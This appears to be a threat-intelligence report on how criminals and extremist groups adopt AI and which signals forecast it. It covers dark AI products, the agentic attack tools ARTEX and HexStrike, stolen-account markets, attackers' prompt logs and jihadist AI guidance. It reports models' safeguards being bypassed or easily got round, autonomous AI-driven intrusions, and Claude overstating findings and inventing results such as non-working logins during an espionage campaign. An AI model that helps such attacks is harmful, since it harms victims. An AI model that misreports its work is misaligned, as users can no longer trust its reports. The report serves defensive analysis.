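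The WormGPT name is still used, though the original product is gone. In Dupont and colleagues' sample from 2025, 50 threads centred on selling, requesting or reviewing criminal AI products, and WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions, more than any other name. Rapid7 reports that the later versions share no code with the original and are often just interfaces to commercial models such as Grok or Mixtral. Counting brands therefore greatly overstates how many separate abilities criminals have. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which Hughes and colleagues summarise, found that 212 services selling access to models with their safeguards bypassed all ran on just eight underlying services.

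These products were a false alarm about hacking but decent evidence that criminals wanted help from AI. Rapid7 thinks some of the tools are useful, mainly for fraud, where buyers use FraudGPT to write scam scripts and convincing emails. A forecaster who asked in 2023 which crimes the buyers had in mind would have done better than one who believed the sellers' promises about malware.

Sales like these are poor evidence of ability because the seller keeps the subscription fee whether or not the tool works. Buyers spend real money, but usually before trying the tool. Renewals would be far more informative than first sales because a customer who pays again has already tried it.

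A seller's reputation can make up for some of this. In March 2026 a member called Snow announced a marketplace for stolen company data that was supposed to use machine learning to sort the files. Snow had made more than 400 posts over four years and received more than 600 positive reactions, and that reputation would lose value if the service failed. Two sellers of AI access in the same Sophos report were new to the markets, yet other members quickly endorsed them. Sophos did not verify what any of the advertised tools could do.

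Security researchers first reported PromptLock, which no one was selling, as AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university prototype. The program used a language model to write malicious scripts while it ran, and Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* lists it among experimental malware. PromptLock was good evidence that such a program could be built, but since no criminal had made it, it didn't show what criminals expected from AI. Before forecasters count a new piece of malware as a signal, they need to know who wrote it and whether anyone used it on a victim.

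### Free attack tools and installation counts

HexStrike AI and ARTEX, two agentic tools for penetration testing, spread in 2025 and 2026. Penetration testing is the legal practice of attacking a client's systems to find their weaknesses. Anyone could download the tools for free, so users could try them without trusting a seller.

ARTEX's developer withdrew it from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 8 October 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that security companies had by then tied it to intrusions by state-aligned groups. Other people kept sharing it, and *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) describes conversations with several of them. Researchers counted every ARTEX console, or control panel, that was reachable from the public internet between 1 June and 24 November.

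| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Exposed consoles found in the whole period | 8,427 |
| First seen after the developer withdrew the tool | 7,596 |
| New consoles per week in August | fewer than 10 |
| New consoles per week after the withdrawal | 900 to 1,300 |
| Online in the final week | about 4,200 |
| Reachable for 30 days or more | 1,458 |

The Hacker News describes ARTEX as by far the most widely deployed tool of its kind, although it is the newest. The publication names HexStrike AI among several others that follow the same pattern.

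An exposed console means only that someone installed the program on a server and left the control panel where a stranger could find it. The owner may be a criminal, a researcher, a student, or a company's security team testing its own defences. The Hacker News cautions that many of the consoles belong to researchers and testers, and that the count includes a console twice if it moves to a new address. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, which could mean that curious people tried the tool and gave up, or that attackers were changing servers often.

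The count can also be too low, because a careful attacker would hide the console, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives a better clue to that number. Researchers had found over 1,400 exposed installations by early November, and at least a tenth were in use alongside other malicious tools. If the same share held for the 4,200 consoles online in late November, at least 420 were being used that way. But security testers use many of the same tools as criminals, and people who installed ARTEX after reading about it in the news may be less harmful on average than the early users.

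Publicity also makes the trend harder to interpret. Eswar (2026), in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks*, reported the FBI's alert in mid-November. On 20 November, users were copying an English translation of the tool about once every two minutes. Some may have been criminals who had just learned of it, and others defenders who wanted to understand the threat.

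The best evidence that attackers benefit from such tools comes from investigations of break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) refers to recent intrusions that attackers had largely automated with agentic tools. Confirmed cases like these show that attackers use the tools in real intrusions, which the existence of thousands of consoles does not show by itself.

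Installation counts gave little or no warning of the first serious use of ARTEX. In August there were too few new consoles to attract much notice, but state-aligned attackers were using ARTEX by early October at the latest, before the large numbers appeared. The counts may still give useful warning about less skilled criminals, who tend to adopt tools after others have shown that they work.

WormGPT attracted great attention despite having little substance. Attackers were using ARTEX before most people had heard of it, and forecasters waiting for a profitable criminal product would have missed it because a free tool needs no sales listing. The release of a free tool that demonstrably works is probably a better early signal than the attention a paid product attracts or the number of installations months later.

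### The price of stolen AI accounts

Most criminals who want AI use the same models as everyone else, often through stolen accounts. Google reported in September 2026 that underground demand for accounts on Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin had risen sharply. Average marketplace prices had more than doubled that year, according to SecurityBrief and Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

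A higher price may mean that criminals value AI more than they did, but prices can also rise for other reasons, some of which would support the opposite forecast.

| Cause | Price of an account | Number sold | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people want AI | Rises | Rises | New sellers enter the market |
| Thieves obtain fewer accounts | Rises | Falls | Arrests, or better protection by owners |
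| AI companies ban misused accounts sooner | Rises for accounts with a guarantee, may fall for others | Unclear, since buyers need replacements | Complaints about accounts that stop working |
| AI companies raise their own prices | Rises | Unclear | The discount stays about the same |
| Sellers offer more of the expensive accounts | The average rises | Need not change | Each type of account costs what it did before |

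If higher demand caused the price rise, a forecaster should expect more criminal use. If scarcity or stronger safeguards caused it, criminals may be getting less AI for their money, and the forecast should stay the same or even fall. A forecaster cannot tell these explanations apart from prices without also knowing how many accounts were sold.

Other reports suggest that the supply of stolen AI accounts has not shrunk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that collects login details for AI tools during its break-ins and sells them to other criminals. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that a single batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers contained thousands of working login sessions for major technology and AI companies. If thieves are offering more accounts for sale and prices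 are still rising, demand has probably grown faster than supply.

Safeguards also seem to matter. Some sellers promise a free replacement if an AI company bans the account, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, a Chinese-language article on an interview that Google's John Hultquist gave to the *Financial Times*. Sellers would have little reason to offer this guarantee unless bans were common. An account with a guarantee is also worth more than one without, so buyers may be paying for the guarantee in part of the price increase.

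The mix of accounts on sale could greatly affect the average price. If 80 of every 100 are chatbot accounts at $5 and the other 20 are coding accounts at $40, the average is $12. If coding accounts then grow to 60 of every 100, the average rises to $26, even though neither price has changed. These figures are invented, but real offers differ by at least as much. Muncaster mentions stolen ChatGPT accounts from 10 cents, while eSentire found a seller renting shared access to a ChatGPT Plus account from $6.99 a month. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some sellers charge by the amount of text the model handles and others by the number of requests.

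Reported discounts are equally hard to compare because they concern different products and sellers. Techzine mentions an early campaign that resold stolen access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90%, and the interview with Hultquist mentions discounts of up to 97%. These figures therefore don't show a trend towards cheaper access.

Many of the buyers may not be attackers. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use these services to reach American models they cannot use directly. Others may just want lower prices. One reseller accidentally exposed its records, which showed nearly 900 active users, but that count doesn't show what they were doing with the models. A forecaster who treats every buyer as a criminal will overestimate criminal demand, perhaps by a lot.

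Buying a cheap account also shows little commitment, though repeated payments over many months would suggest that the account earns back its cost. To make prices useful, a forecaster should follow one type of account with the same guarantee, express its price as a share of the official price, and record how many accounts sell. Coding accounts are probably the best choice for forecasts about hacking, though legitimate programmers also want cheap ones.

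### The share of listings that claim AI

In an interview with Help Net Security, Benoît Dupont, the criminologist who led the study of 163 forum conversations, suggested monitoring a broader measure, the share of malicious products and services on forums, markets and Telegram channels that claim to use AI. Once that share passed certain thresholds, researchers could say with more confidence that criminal AI had moved from experiments to industrial use. Sellers are unlikely to hide their use of AI, since they advertise it to beat their competitors.

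A share has an advantage over a simple count, which can grow just because the market grows or researchers start watching more channels. Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold increase. Muncaster also reports that sellers use Telegram bots to distribute their products automatically and keep the same offer on several channels in case one closes. These methods can multiply posts without adding products or customers, so a share should count each seller's product once, however often the seller posts it.

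Dupont conceded that "advertising does not mean adoption", but the larger weakness is that sellers now use "AI" as a marketing term. In April 2026 Sophos saw a seller advertising a connection to Claude among the new features of an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an attack tool that long predates chatbots. Sophos judged that sellers often use such labels to stand out, even when the change mainly adds convenience. If enough sellers do this, the share of AI listings will rise while criminals' abilities stay much the same.

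The share could also fall as AI becomes more useful. Sellers stop mentioning a feature once every rival has it, and someone who writes ordinary malware with Claude's help may never mention AI in the listing. The measure is therefore most informative early in adoption, when false claims are also most common.

Sorting the listings by the crime they serve would help. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, divides the trade into six stages and finds 86% of AI-related content in the early ones, where members discuss techniques and build their abilities. Only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events were in the later execution and extraction stages. AI posts were also rare in the acquisition stage but drew noticeably more engagement than other posts there. A single share for the whole forum would have hidden these differences between stages.

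A rise in the share of listings that advertise AI may be only weak evidence that AI is becoming useful to criminals. Suppose, using invented percentages, that this share has an 80% chance of doubling in a year if AI is becoming operationally useful to buyers and a 60% chance if "AI" is merely fashionable. The likelihood ratio for a doubling is then only 1.33, no higher than for the forum boast in the earlier example. Now suppose that the number of AI products that still have paying customers after six months has a 60% chance of doubling if AI is becoming useful and a 15% chance if it is not. That ratio is 4, which reflects the assumption that sellers find it harder to keep paying customers than to add a new label.

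Dupont also suggested watching for fast-growing, highly coordinated scams, using victims' reports, intercepted messages and the creation of new accounts. These data measure harm more directly than listings do, but they become available later, and a surge in scams may have nothing to do with AI. They are therefore better for checking whether a rise in AI listings reflected real misuse than for predicting such a rise.

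## What attackers' private records and AI companies' logs show

People who post on forums or advertise tools often gain if readers believe them. A ransomware crew's internal chat has far fewer readers, and someone typing instructions into a chatbot usually expects no human to read them. These private records more closely reflect what attackers do with AI, and they include dates. But outsiders get them only through a leak, an attacker's carelessness or an AI company's monitoring, so they are patchy and often months old.

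### A ransomware group's internal chats

In February 2025 an unknown person leaked roughly 200,000 internal messages from Black Basta, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, covering the year to September 2024. The security company Trellix found that members used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, reword text, fix code, convert malware from one programming language to another and collect information about victims.

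A ransomware group could do all of this before ChatGPT, but the messages are evidence that professionals were using AI in real operations when forums suggested little interest in it. Sophos' surveys of November 2023, near the start of the leaked messages, and January 2025, soon after their end, both found little discussion of AI. Criminals apparently had little to say about a chatbot that helped with letters and debugging. The lack of discussion was therefore a poor indicator of whether professionals used AI, though it may have accurately reflected how little AI changed their work.

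The chats have weaknesses too. A member can exaggerate to impress a boss, and the leaker could have held back some messages. The newest messages were more than four months old when they leaked, so a forecaster would have been reading about models that AI companies had since improved on.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

AI coding tools log prompts on the user's own computer. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos collected logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online. Biasini calls the collection "a significant corpus" and says it came from people using Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), Cursor and Gemini. Whatever its size, the collection covers only attackers careless enough to expose their logs, so it can show what some of them do but not how common that behavior is among attackers.

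In the logs, some actors used AI to write malicious software, others to expand criminal campaigns, and many to look for software vulnerabilities. Some in this last group were seeking bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws. Bounty hunting is usually legal, so a forecaster should not count everyone in the group as a threat actor.

Results depended heavily on the user's skill. Novices could build malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools did little and the novices could not improve them. Skilled users got sophisticated software, and Axios reports that some benefited from automated searches for zero-days, which are flaws that a software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

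A French-speaking attacker, whom Talos took to be a novice or intermediate developer, used AI to build an automated system for exploiting a publicly known flaw. The system scanned 9,180 computers and stole login details and source code from 54 of them, a success rate of about 0.6%. A low rate matters little when the attacker can scan thousands of machines with hardly any extra work.

A break-in is an incomplete measure of success, as another set of logs shows. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker so inexperienced that they asked Claude to edit a résumé containing their full name and location. AI helped this person get into at least 14 companies, but they still had to find a way to make money from the stolen data. They asked for ideas and eventually got a list, but nothing in the logs confirms that any of the ideas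 made money. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding from the forums that writing code was seldom what held criminals back.

Forum members complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards had become hard to find and soon stopped working, but Talos found that most actors in its logs got the models to comply without any sophisticated method. It also found that an actor whose model refused could switch to one without safeguards. The complaints may have come from members who failed, since people who get what they want have no reason to post. A forecaster who relied on the complaints would have overestimated how much safeguards slowed attackers.

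### What AI companies learn from misused accounts

AI companies can watch misuse as it happens, including failed attempts. In August, Anthropic (2025) published cases that included malware made by someone who could not code, a chatbot for romance fraud, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service selling fake identities. Several were ordinary frauds that needed no breakthrough in AI.

In a later study, Anthropic rated the risk posed by actors who misused its models for hacking. The share rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second, in under a year. Most of the growth came from some of the most harmful activities, such as moving through a victim's network after the first break-in.

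The share of actors who pose at least a medium risk can rise even if their number does not. Suppose the company catches 100 actors in the first half, of whom 33 pose at least a medium risk. If 41 of the other 67 then leave for a rival's models, the share rises to 56% (33 of 59). Anthropic reports a growing number of actors, which makes this explanation less likely, but better detection could also raise that number.

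Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need great technical skill to carry out every stage of an attack, but Talos stresses that what attackers get from AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Both can be right, because unskilled attackers may now attempt every stage and still do most of them badly. The attacker with 14 victims and no confirmed income is an example.

The main limit of these reports is that each company sees only its own products and the users it catches, and the best attackers have reasons to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by a China-linked espionage group that ran freely available models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. Company logs therefore probably overrepresent careless and unskilled attackers, as the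 Talos collection does.

### A dated sequence of AI in attacks

Google's trackers cover more than one company's logs would, because they combine misuse of Gemini with Google's wider research and with break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response unit. The sequence below draws on five of these trackers, Anthropic's November 2025 report and a series of intrusions in Mexico. It separates the date of each event from the date the public learned of it.

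| When it happened | Actor | What happened | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Russian state group | Malware that consulted an AI model while running, used against Ukraine | July 2025 |
| September 2025 | Chinese state-backed group | Espionage against about 30 organisations, with AI agents doing most of the work | November 2025 |
| October to December 2025 | Several state groups | Faster research, phishing and coding, with no breakthrough | February 2026 |
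| From December 2025 | One unidentified attacker | Theft of data from Mexican government networks with a chatbot's help | February 2026 |
| By May 2026 | Professional criminals | A zero-day attack tool that Google believes they developed with AI | May 2026 |
| April to June 2026 | Criminal seeking money | Mass theft of login details with a system built and launched in under six hours | September 2026 |
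| By November 2026 | Russian-speaking operator | A system that turned software fixes into attacks without a person directing it | November 2026 |

In November 2025 Google listed five malware families with new AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. One of those three, used by a Russian group, queried a model for the commands it needed to collect files and system information. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already reported this malware in July. Ordinary malware already contains such commands, so using a model had no obvious benefit for the attacker.

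In its February tracker, Google reported productivity gains among state groups but still no capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. It also found a direct link between chatbot use and an attack. One actor used Gemini to look for specific email accounts, and soon afterwards Google saw the same actor send phishing messages to all of them.

The Mexican intrusions became public that same month. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, had found an attacker's conversations with Claude, and Bloomberg reported that the attacker stole about 150 gigabytes of government data, including records linked to 195 million taxpayers. The attacker also used ChatGPT, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the public bodies named in the report denied being breached. If Gambit's account is right, one person with commercial chatbots did damage that people would normally expect from a team.

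In May Google announced the first zero-day attack tool that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminals had planned to use the tool against many targets at once, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this. Google had high confidence that AI was involved because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and used AI only for the programming. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss. The tool worked only for attackers who already had a valid login.

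If Google did stop the attack, the criminals had both the ability and the intent to carry it out. A forecast of "a mass attack using an AI-developed zero-day by June 2026" would then have failed because defenders intervened, and a forecaster who looked only at the outcome might wrongly conclude that the criminals weren't ready.

The September tracker's main case, the six-hour login theft already described, happened in the second quarter of 2026. The criminal's AI agents fixed their own errors as they worked and collected thousands of login details belonging to other organisations. CyberInsider notes that Google considered the operation significant for its speed and independence rather than its hacking techniques, which were already familiar. Google separately found an exposed server where another agent-based system was sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar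 secrets.

On 16 November Google published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its central case was a system that compared software before and after each fix, worked out what the fix had repaired and attacked computers that had not yet installed it. Google's analysts believe no human took part in any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Stolen data on the same server as the system pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

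It is less clear which threshold attackers had crossed. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is compatible with an unattended attack if a person set up the system and then left it to run. A person evidently had to set it up, because the settings included a note on where the user should enter account keys.

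News reports also differ on what Google had not yet seen two months earlier. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, and Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, presents the November case as the first. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had seen no autonomous system that both found and exploited zero-days. The November system worked from flaws that software makers had already fixed, so it would not count as the first under CyberInsider's description. Two forecasters who had each predicted "autonomous attacks by the end of 2026" could therefore score the same event differently.

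Most of these cases are better evidence that AI is useful in operations than that it produces new results. Google's John Hultquist said attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Riley describes a late-summer campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, beginning four days after two flaws in print-management software were disclosed. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build the attack code.

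Speed also produces many attack programs that do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Counting such programs is now about as unhelpful for forecasting as counting boasts on forums.

Google's count of zero-days used in attacks also rose, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws. But August is a single month, and defenders with better tools may also be noticing attacks they would once have missed.

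Google's commercial interest is another reason for caution. The November announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" also promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a product for protecting customers from such attacks. The detailed cases deserve more trust than that claim, especially where Google admits that it has not seen something or that attackers' tools fail.

### Doubts about Anthropic's espionage case

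The most disputed entry in the sequence is the Chinese campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* summarises the company's account, which says a state-backed group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few. The account also says AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at four to six decision points in each attempt.

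Several security researchers were unconvinced. Some pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker in their own networks, so outsiders could not check its account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everybody else. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Some people also suspected that an AI company gains from a story that makes its product look powerful enough to frighten governments.

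Anthropic had conceded part of this in its report, writing that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output. The company described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The percentage it reported also covered only the tactical work during the campaign, not the effort people put into building the system beforehand.

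Later events have weakened Tentler's objection. Google and Gambit, working separately from Anthropic, both described attackers getting long stretches of useful work out of AI in 2026, and logs left by a low-skilled attacker show the same thing. It is now hard to argue that the 2025 campaign was implausible. But these cases do not confirm Anthropic's details. The figure of 80% to 90% still comes from the company's reading of its own logs, and forecasters should treat it as a rough estimate from an interested party.

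Even without new methods, a campaign can be useful to a spy agency if it lets a few people pursue 30 targets at once. But outsiders can't tell whether AI improved this group's results, because the campaign had only a few successes and they have no figures for the group's earlier campaigns.

### Did public talk come first?

The table below compares each development with the earliest matching talk or advertising that researchers had found in public criminal markets. It includes two kinds of low-skilled use because the sequence above mostly involves skilled actors.

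| Development | Actor | Closest public criminal talk | Compared with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with AI-written messages, documented by August 2025 | Mostly low-skilled | Advertisements for FraudGPT in 2023 | Earlier |
| Malware that consults an AI model, June 2025 | Elite, Russian state | One admittedly imaginary product by January 2025, and no serious malware of this kind on sale by mid-2026 | Not at all |
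| Espionage by AI agents, September 2025 | Elite, Chinese state | Ideas about ransom negotiation in early 2025, but little on agents in attacks until 2026 | Later |
| Mexican government intrusions, from December 2025 | Single attacker of unclear skill | Many members adopt Claude in January 2026, mainly for ordinary coding | Same time for the tool, not at all for this use |
| Zero-day tool developed with AI, by May 2026 | Professional criminals | Speculation about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no credible account of success | Same time, as speculation only |
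| Login theft by agents in under six hours, April to June 2026 | Professional criminal | A tool advertised as producing autonomous agents, by February 2026 | Earlier |
| Break-ins at 14 companies, by June 2026 | Low-skilled | Dark AI sellers' promises in 2023 | Earlier, by about three years |
| Unattended attacks based on software fixes, by November 2026 | Russian-speaking operator of unclear skill | An autonomous hacking tool on sale, reported in October 2026 | About the same time |

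Public talk came earlier in three of the eight cases, and each time the earliest match was an advertisement. Many similar advertisements proved to be poor predictions. Someone who believed the dark AI sellers in 2023 would have expected beginners to be breaking into companies that year, and would have been wrong for most of the next three years. Google had not seen such capabilities in real use when it noted the advertised agent tool in February, so that advertisement, which seems like a good prediction in hindsight, looked just like the failed ones at the time.

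The result also depends on how strictly one matches talk to events. Criminals predicted nearly everything by early 2025 if any mention of autonomous AI counts, but only fraud clearly qualifies if the speaker must have described the specific use and tried it. Fraud qualifies because forum members discussed using AI in their own spam and romance scams. In 2025, Google found a similar emphasis among sellers, who advertised almost every notable AI tool on the underground market as helping with phishing.

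Public criminal talk gave no usable warning about elite actors. In the two clearest state cases, matching talk was either absent or came later. This is unsurprising, since spy agencies do not need to shop or seek advice on criminal forums. Forum talk is more useful for low-skilled actors, who ask for help in public and complain when something fails. Its usefulness for professional criminals falls in between. They buy and sell in the same markets as beginners, but a group with a valuable zero-day loses it by talking about it.

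The comparison is rough. Researchers collected the forum data for other purposes and may have missed earlier posts, which would move some entries from "not at all" to "earlier". Investigators may also have missed earlier attacks, which would move entries the other way. Eight cases are too few to calculate a likelihood ratio, especially since investigators chose them as interesting enough to publish.

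### How much warning private records give

Most private records are good evidence of when attackers began using AI, but they give little advance warning. When Google sees an actor use Gemini to choose phishing targets, the attack may follow within days. Records of trials and failed projects are more promising for forecasting because they show what a group wants to do before it is able to do it.

HexStrike, one of the free agentic tools already discussed, is a rare case in which both trial and live use can be dated. In the last quarter of 2025, Google saw APT31, a Chinese state group, trying out the tool and planning tests against specific American targets. By May 2026, Google had analysed a suspected China-linked actor's use of HexStrike against a Japanese technology company. The interval between trial and live use was at most a little over seven months, though the two groups may be different.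 Someone reading forums would have had no comparable warning of either group's activity.

Failed attempts can also show what attackers expect. SiliconANGLE reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack system and was still trying to build it when Google disabled its accounts. The November tracker again mentioned a China-linked group building such a system, probably for spying. Repeated attempts are good evidence of intent, and each one suggests that the group expects the technology to work soon. They are weaker evidence of timing, because a ban may delay a group by a week or push it to models that nobody monitors.

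A company's statement that it has not yet seen something deserves much less weight. In February 2026 Google had no evidence of agentic tools in real use, although Anthropic had already reported a case. Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks by September either, but its November tracker included them. This is partly because the reports lag behind events. The September tracker covered April to June, so it was already more than two months out of date when it appeared. "Not yet observed" in a quarterly report means that one company had not noticed something by the end of the previous quarter, and in 2026 that was no basis for assuming it would stay absent through the next quarter.

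## What extremist groups say and teach about AI

Criminals mostly discuss AI to trade or to get work done. Extremist groups also write to recruit, instruct and frighten people, so a forecaster has to ask who each message was for. Outsiders see four main kinds of material. Official statements come from a group's media arm and show what its leaders want followers to believe. How-to guides, only some of them official, teach followers to use a tool. Supporters' chat shows what sympathisers are curious about, though many of them have no real tie to the group. Accounts of plots, usually from police, courts or defectors, show what plotters did with AI.

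### The Khorasan branch's advice to its readers

Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has given the most explicit official advice about AI. Its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, carries a technology bulletin for supporters. *Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) analysed the seven issues of the bulletin from July 2023 to June 2025. The first six dealt mainly with passwords, tracking, messaging apps and the removal of extremist posts. AI became prominent only in the seventh, which called using it a religious obligation for every individual believer.

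ISKP soon withdrew that label as a mistake, reportedly after other jihadist groups ridiculed it (Harmouch 2026, *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*). It kept the practical advice, and the magazine's next issue again had a bulletin on AI. That issue probably appeared in 2026, since ICCT's *Four Years of Voice of Khurasan* (2026) counts the June issue as the last of 2025.

The June bulletin recommended AI for translating, writing persuasive messages and analysing what opponents say. It also promised readers knowledge about warfare. But according to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, it did not discuss using AI to plan or carry out attacks. Some of ISKP's suggestions were banal, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business.

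ISKP was just as concerned about exposure. The bulletin compared four chatbots in a table with five columns, three of which covered data storage, memory and privacy. It discouraged readers from using two of the chatbots for anything sensitive. These fears are more credible than the praise, because the advice was meant for ISKP's own supporters and bad advice could get them arrested.

The praise may not even reflect ISKP's own thinking. Broekaert and Clarke ran the bulletin's main argument for adopting AI through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, which classified the passage as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if a chatbot did write the passage, its confident claims about AI are weak evidence of what ISKP had learned from using it. Broekaert and Clarke also found that both bulletins showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

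ISKP had a more practical reason to want AI. According to ICCT, counter-terrorism operations had reportedly killed or arrested members of its media arm and broken up its online translation and distribution networks. ISKP could use a chatbot to replace the translators it lost. The same losses may explain why ISKP published so little in the second half of 2025, so forecasters can't infer from its low output that it lost interest in AI.

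### Al-Qaeda's longer view

Harmouch compared how the Islamic State and al-Qaeda write about AI and found that each movement's attitude follows from how it fights. The Islamic State wants visible results quickly, so its networks treat AI as a tool to master now. Al-Qaeda sees itself in a war that will last for generations and is counting on outlasting an enemy with better technology.

Her main example is the Anaziat Foundation, a pro-al-Qaeda publisher. In 2025 it devoted six consecutive instalments of a series on the law of war to Arabic translations of Western writing about AI, cyberwar and technological change. The texts are about whether AI changes the nature of war or only the way people fight. The series does not conclude against AI, but the idea that human will decides who wins recurs in it.

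This difference in how the movements talk is a poor guide to which of them will use AI first. Al-Qaeda's supporters were circulating images that were probably AI-generated as early as 2023. In 2024, a group linked to al-Qaeda published a guide to chatbots, a year before ISKP's bulletin. The United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was using AI to translate its messages. A forecast that al-Qaeda would adopt AI late because its thinkers are patient would have been wrong about propaganda.

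The two movements share several fears. Al-Qaeda-linked militants have warned that deepfakes, or convincing fake recordings, could help outsiders infiltrate or manipulate their online discussions. Some also argued in posts that relying on AI for religious research reveals ignorance. In March 2024, after an Islamic State supporter circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader, supporters debated whether a tool trained on unbelievers' data was permissible. They kept making the videos but blurred the newsreader's face in later ones, apparently to respect a ban on depicting living beings.

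### What supporters discuss

In November 2025, someone on a pro-Islamic State website urged other supporters to make AI part of their operations, according to the Associated Press report *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025). The post praised AI for being easy to use, noted that intelligence agencies feared it would help recruitment, and added, "So make their nightmares into reality." The writer had taken the prediction about recruitment from the agencies, so the post is not independent evidence for it.

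Discussions that seem private are more informative, but they are still weak evidence of ability. Broekaert and Clarke searched in English, French, Arabic, Pashto and Urdu across every channel on the Islamic State's main server on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform, but did not search private chats. Supporters there asked chatbots about explosives and cyberattacks, and some discussed using AI to write code for armed drones but shared no working code. Another user said a model running on their own computer wrote "flawless" code, but outsiders could not check what the code did.

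Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, covers a wider range of groups, drawing on monitoring by Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats. Moonshot's researchers saw jihadist Telegram channels devoted to teaching people about AI, and Islamic State supporters asking for advice on dark AI. They concluded that extremists were becoming more skilled and organised in their use of AI but remained well behind cybercriminals. Neves gives no sample size or counts, so the article is evidence that these discussions exist, but not of how common they are or how fast they are growing.

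Moonshot's examples are also easy to misattribute. The users who shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions were sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws do not bind them. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), which is mostly about jihadists, attributes the same behaviour to "extremist actors". A forecaster who read only the DW article could easily count this behaviour as evidence about the Islamic State.

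Moonshot's most worrying examples come from the Com, a loose online network in which hackers mix with people who extort, harass and promote violence for its own sake. Sellers there advertise AI tools for finding victims' personal details and controlling malware. One tool was still in development, and the sellers' claims deserve no more trust than those of the dark AI sellers in 2023. But some members of the Com already belong to successful hacking groups. If techniques pass from criminals to extremists, as Neves argues, proven use among criminals may give earlier warning than anything extremists write about AI.

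### Use came before official guidance

The dates below mix public messages with conduct that became known later.

| When | What happened | Kind of material |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Foreign operatives train commanders of a Nigerian Islamic State affiliate to use AI | Conduct, described by former members |
| August 2023 | An unofficial pro-Islamic State publisher explains how to use ChatGPT safely | Guide |
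| March 2024 | A supporter circulates an AI-generated news bulletin after the Moscow concert hall attack | Supporter activity |
| 2024 | An al-Qaeda-linked group publishes a guide to chatbots | Guide |
| April 2025 | Police in Vienna arrest an Islamic State sympathiser who had asked ChatGPT about explosives | Plotter's conduct |
| June 2025 | ISKP tells its readers to use AI | Official statement and guide |
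| November 2025 | A car bomb in Delhi kills 11 people, and investigators later allege that ChatGPT helped with research | Plotters' conduct |

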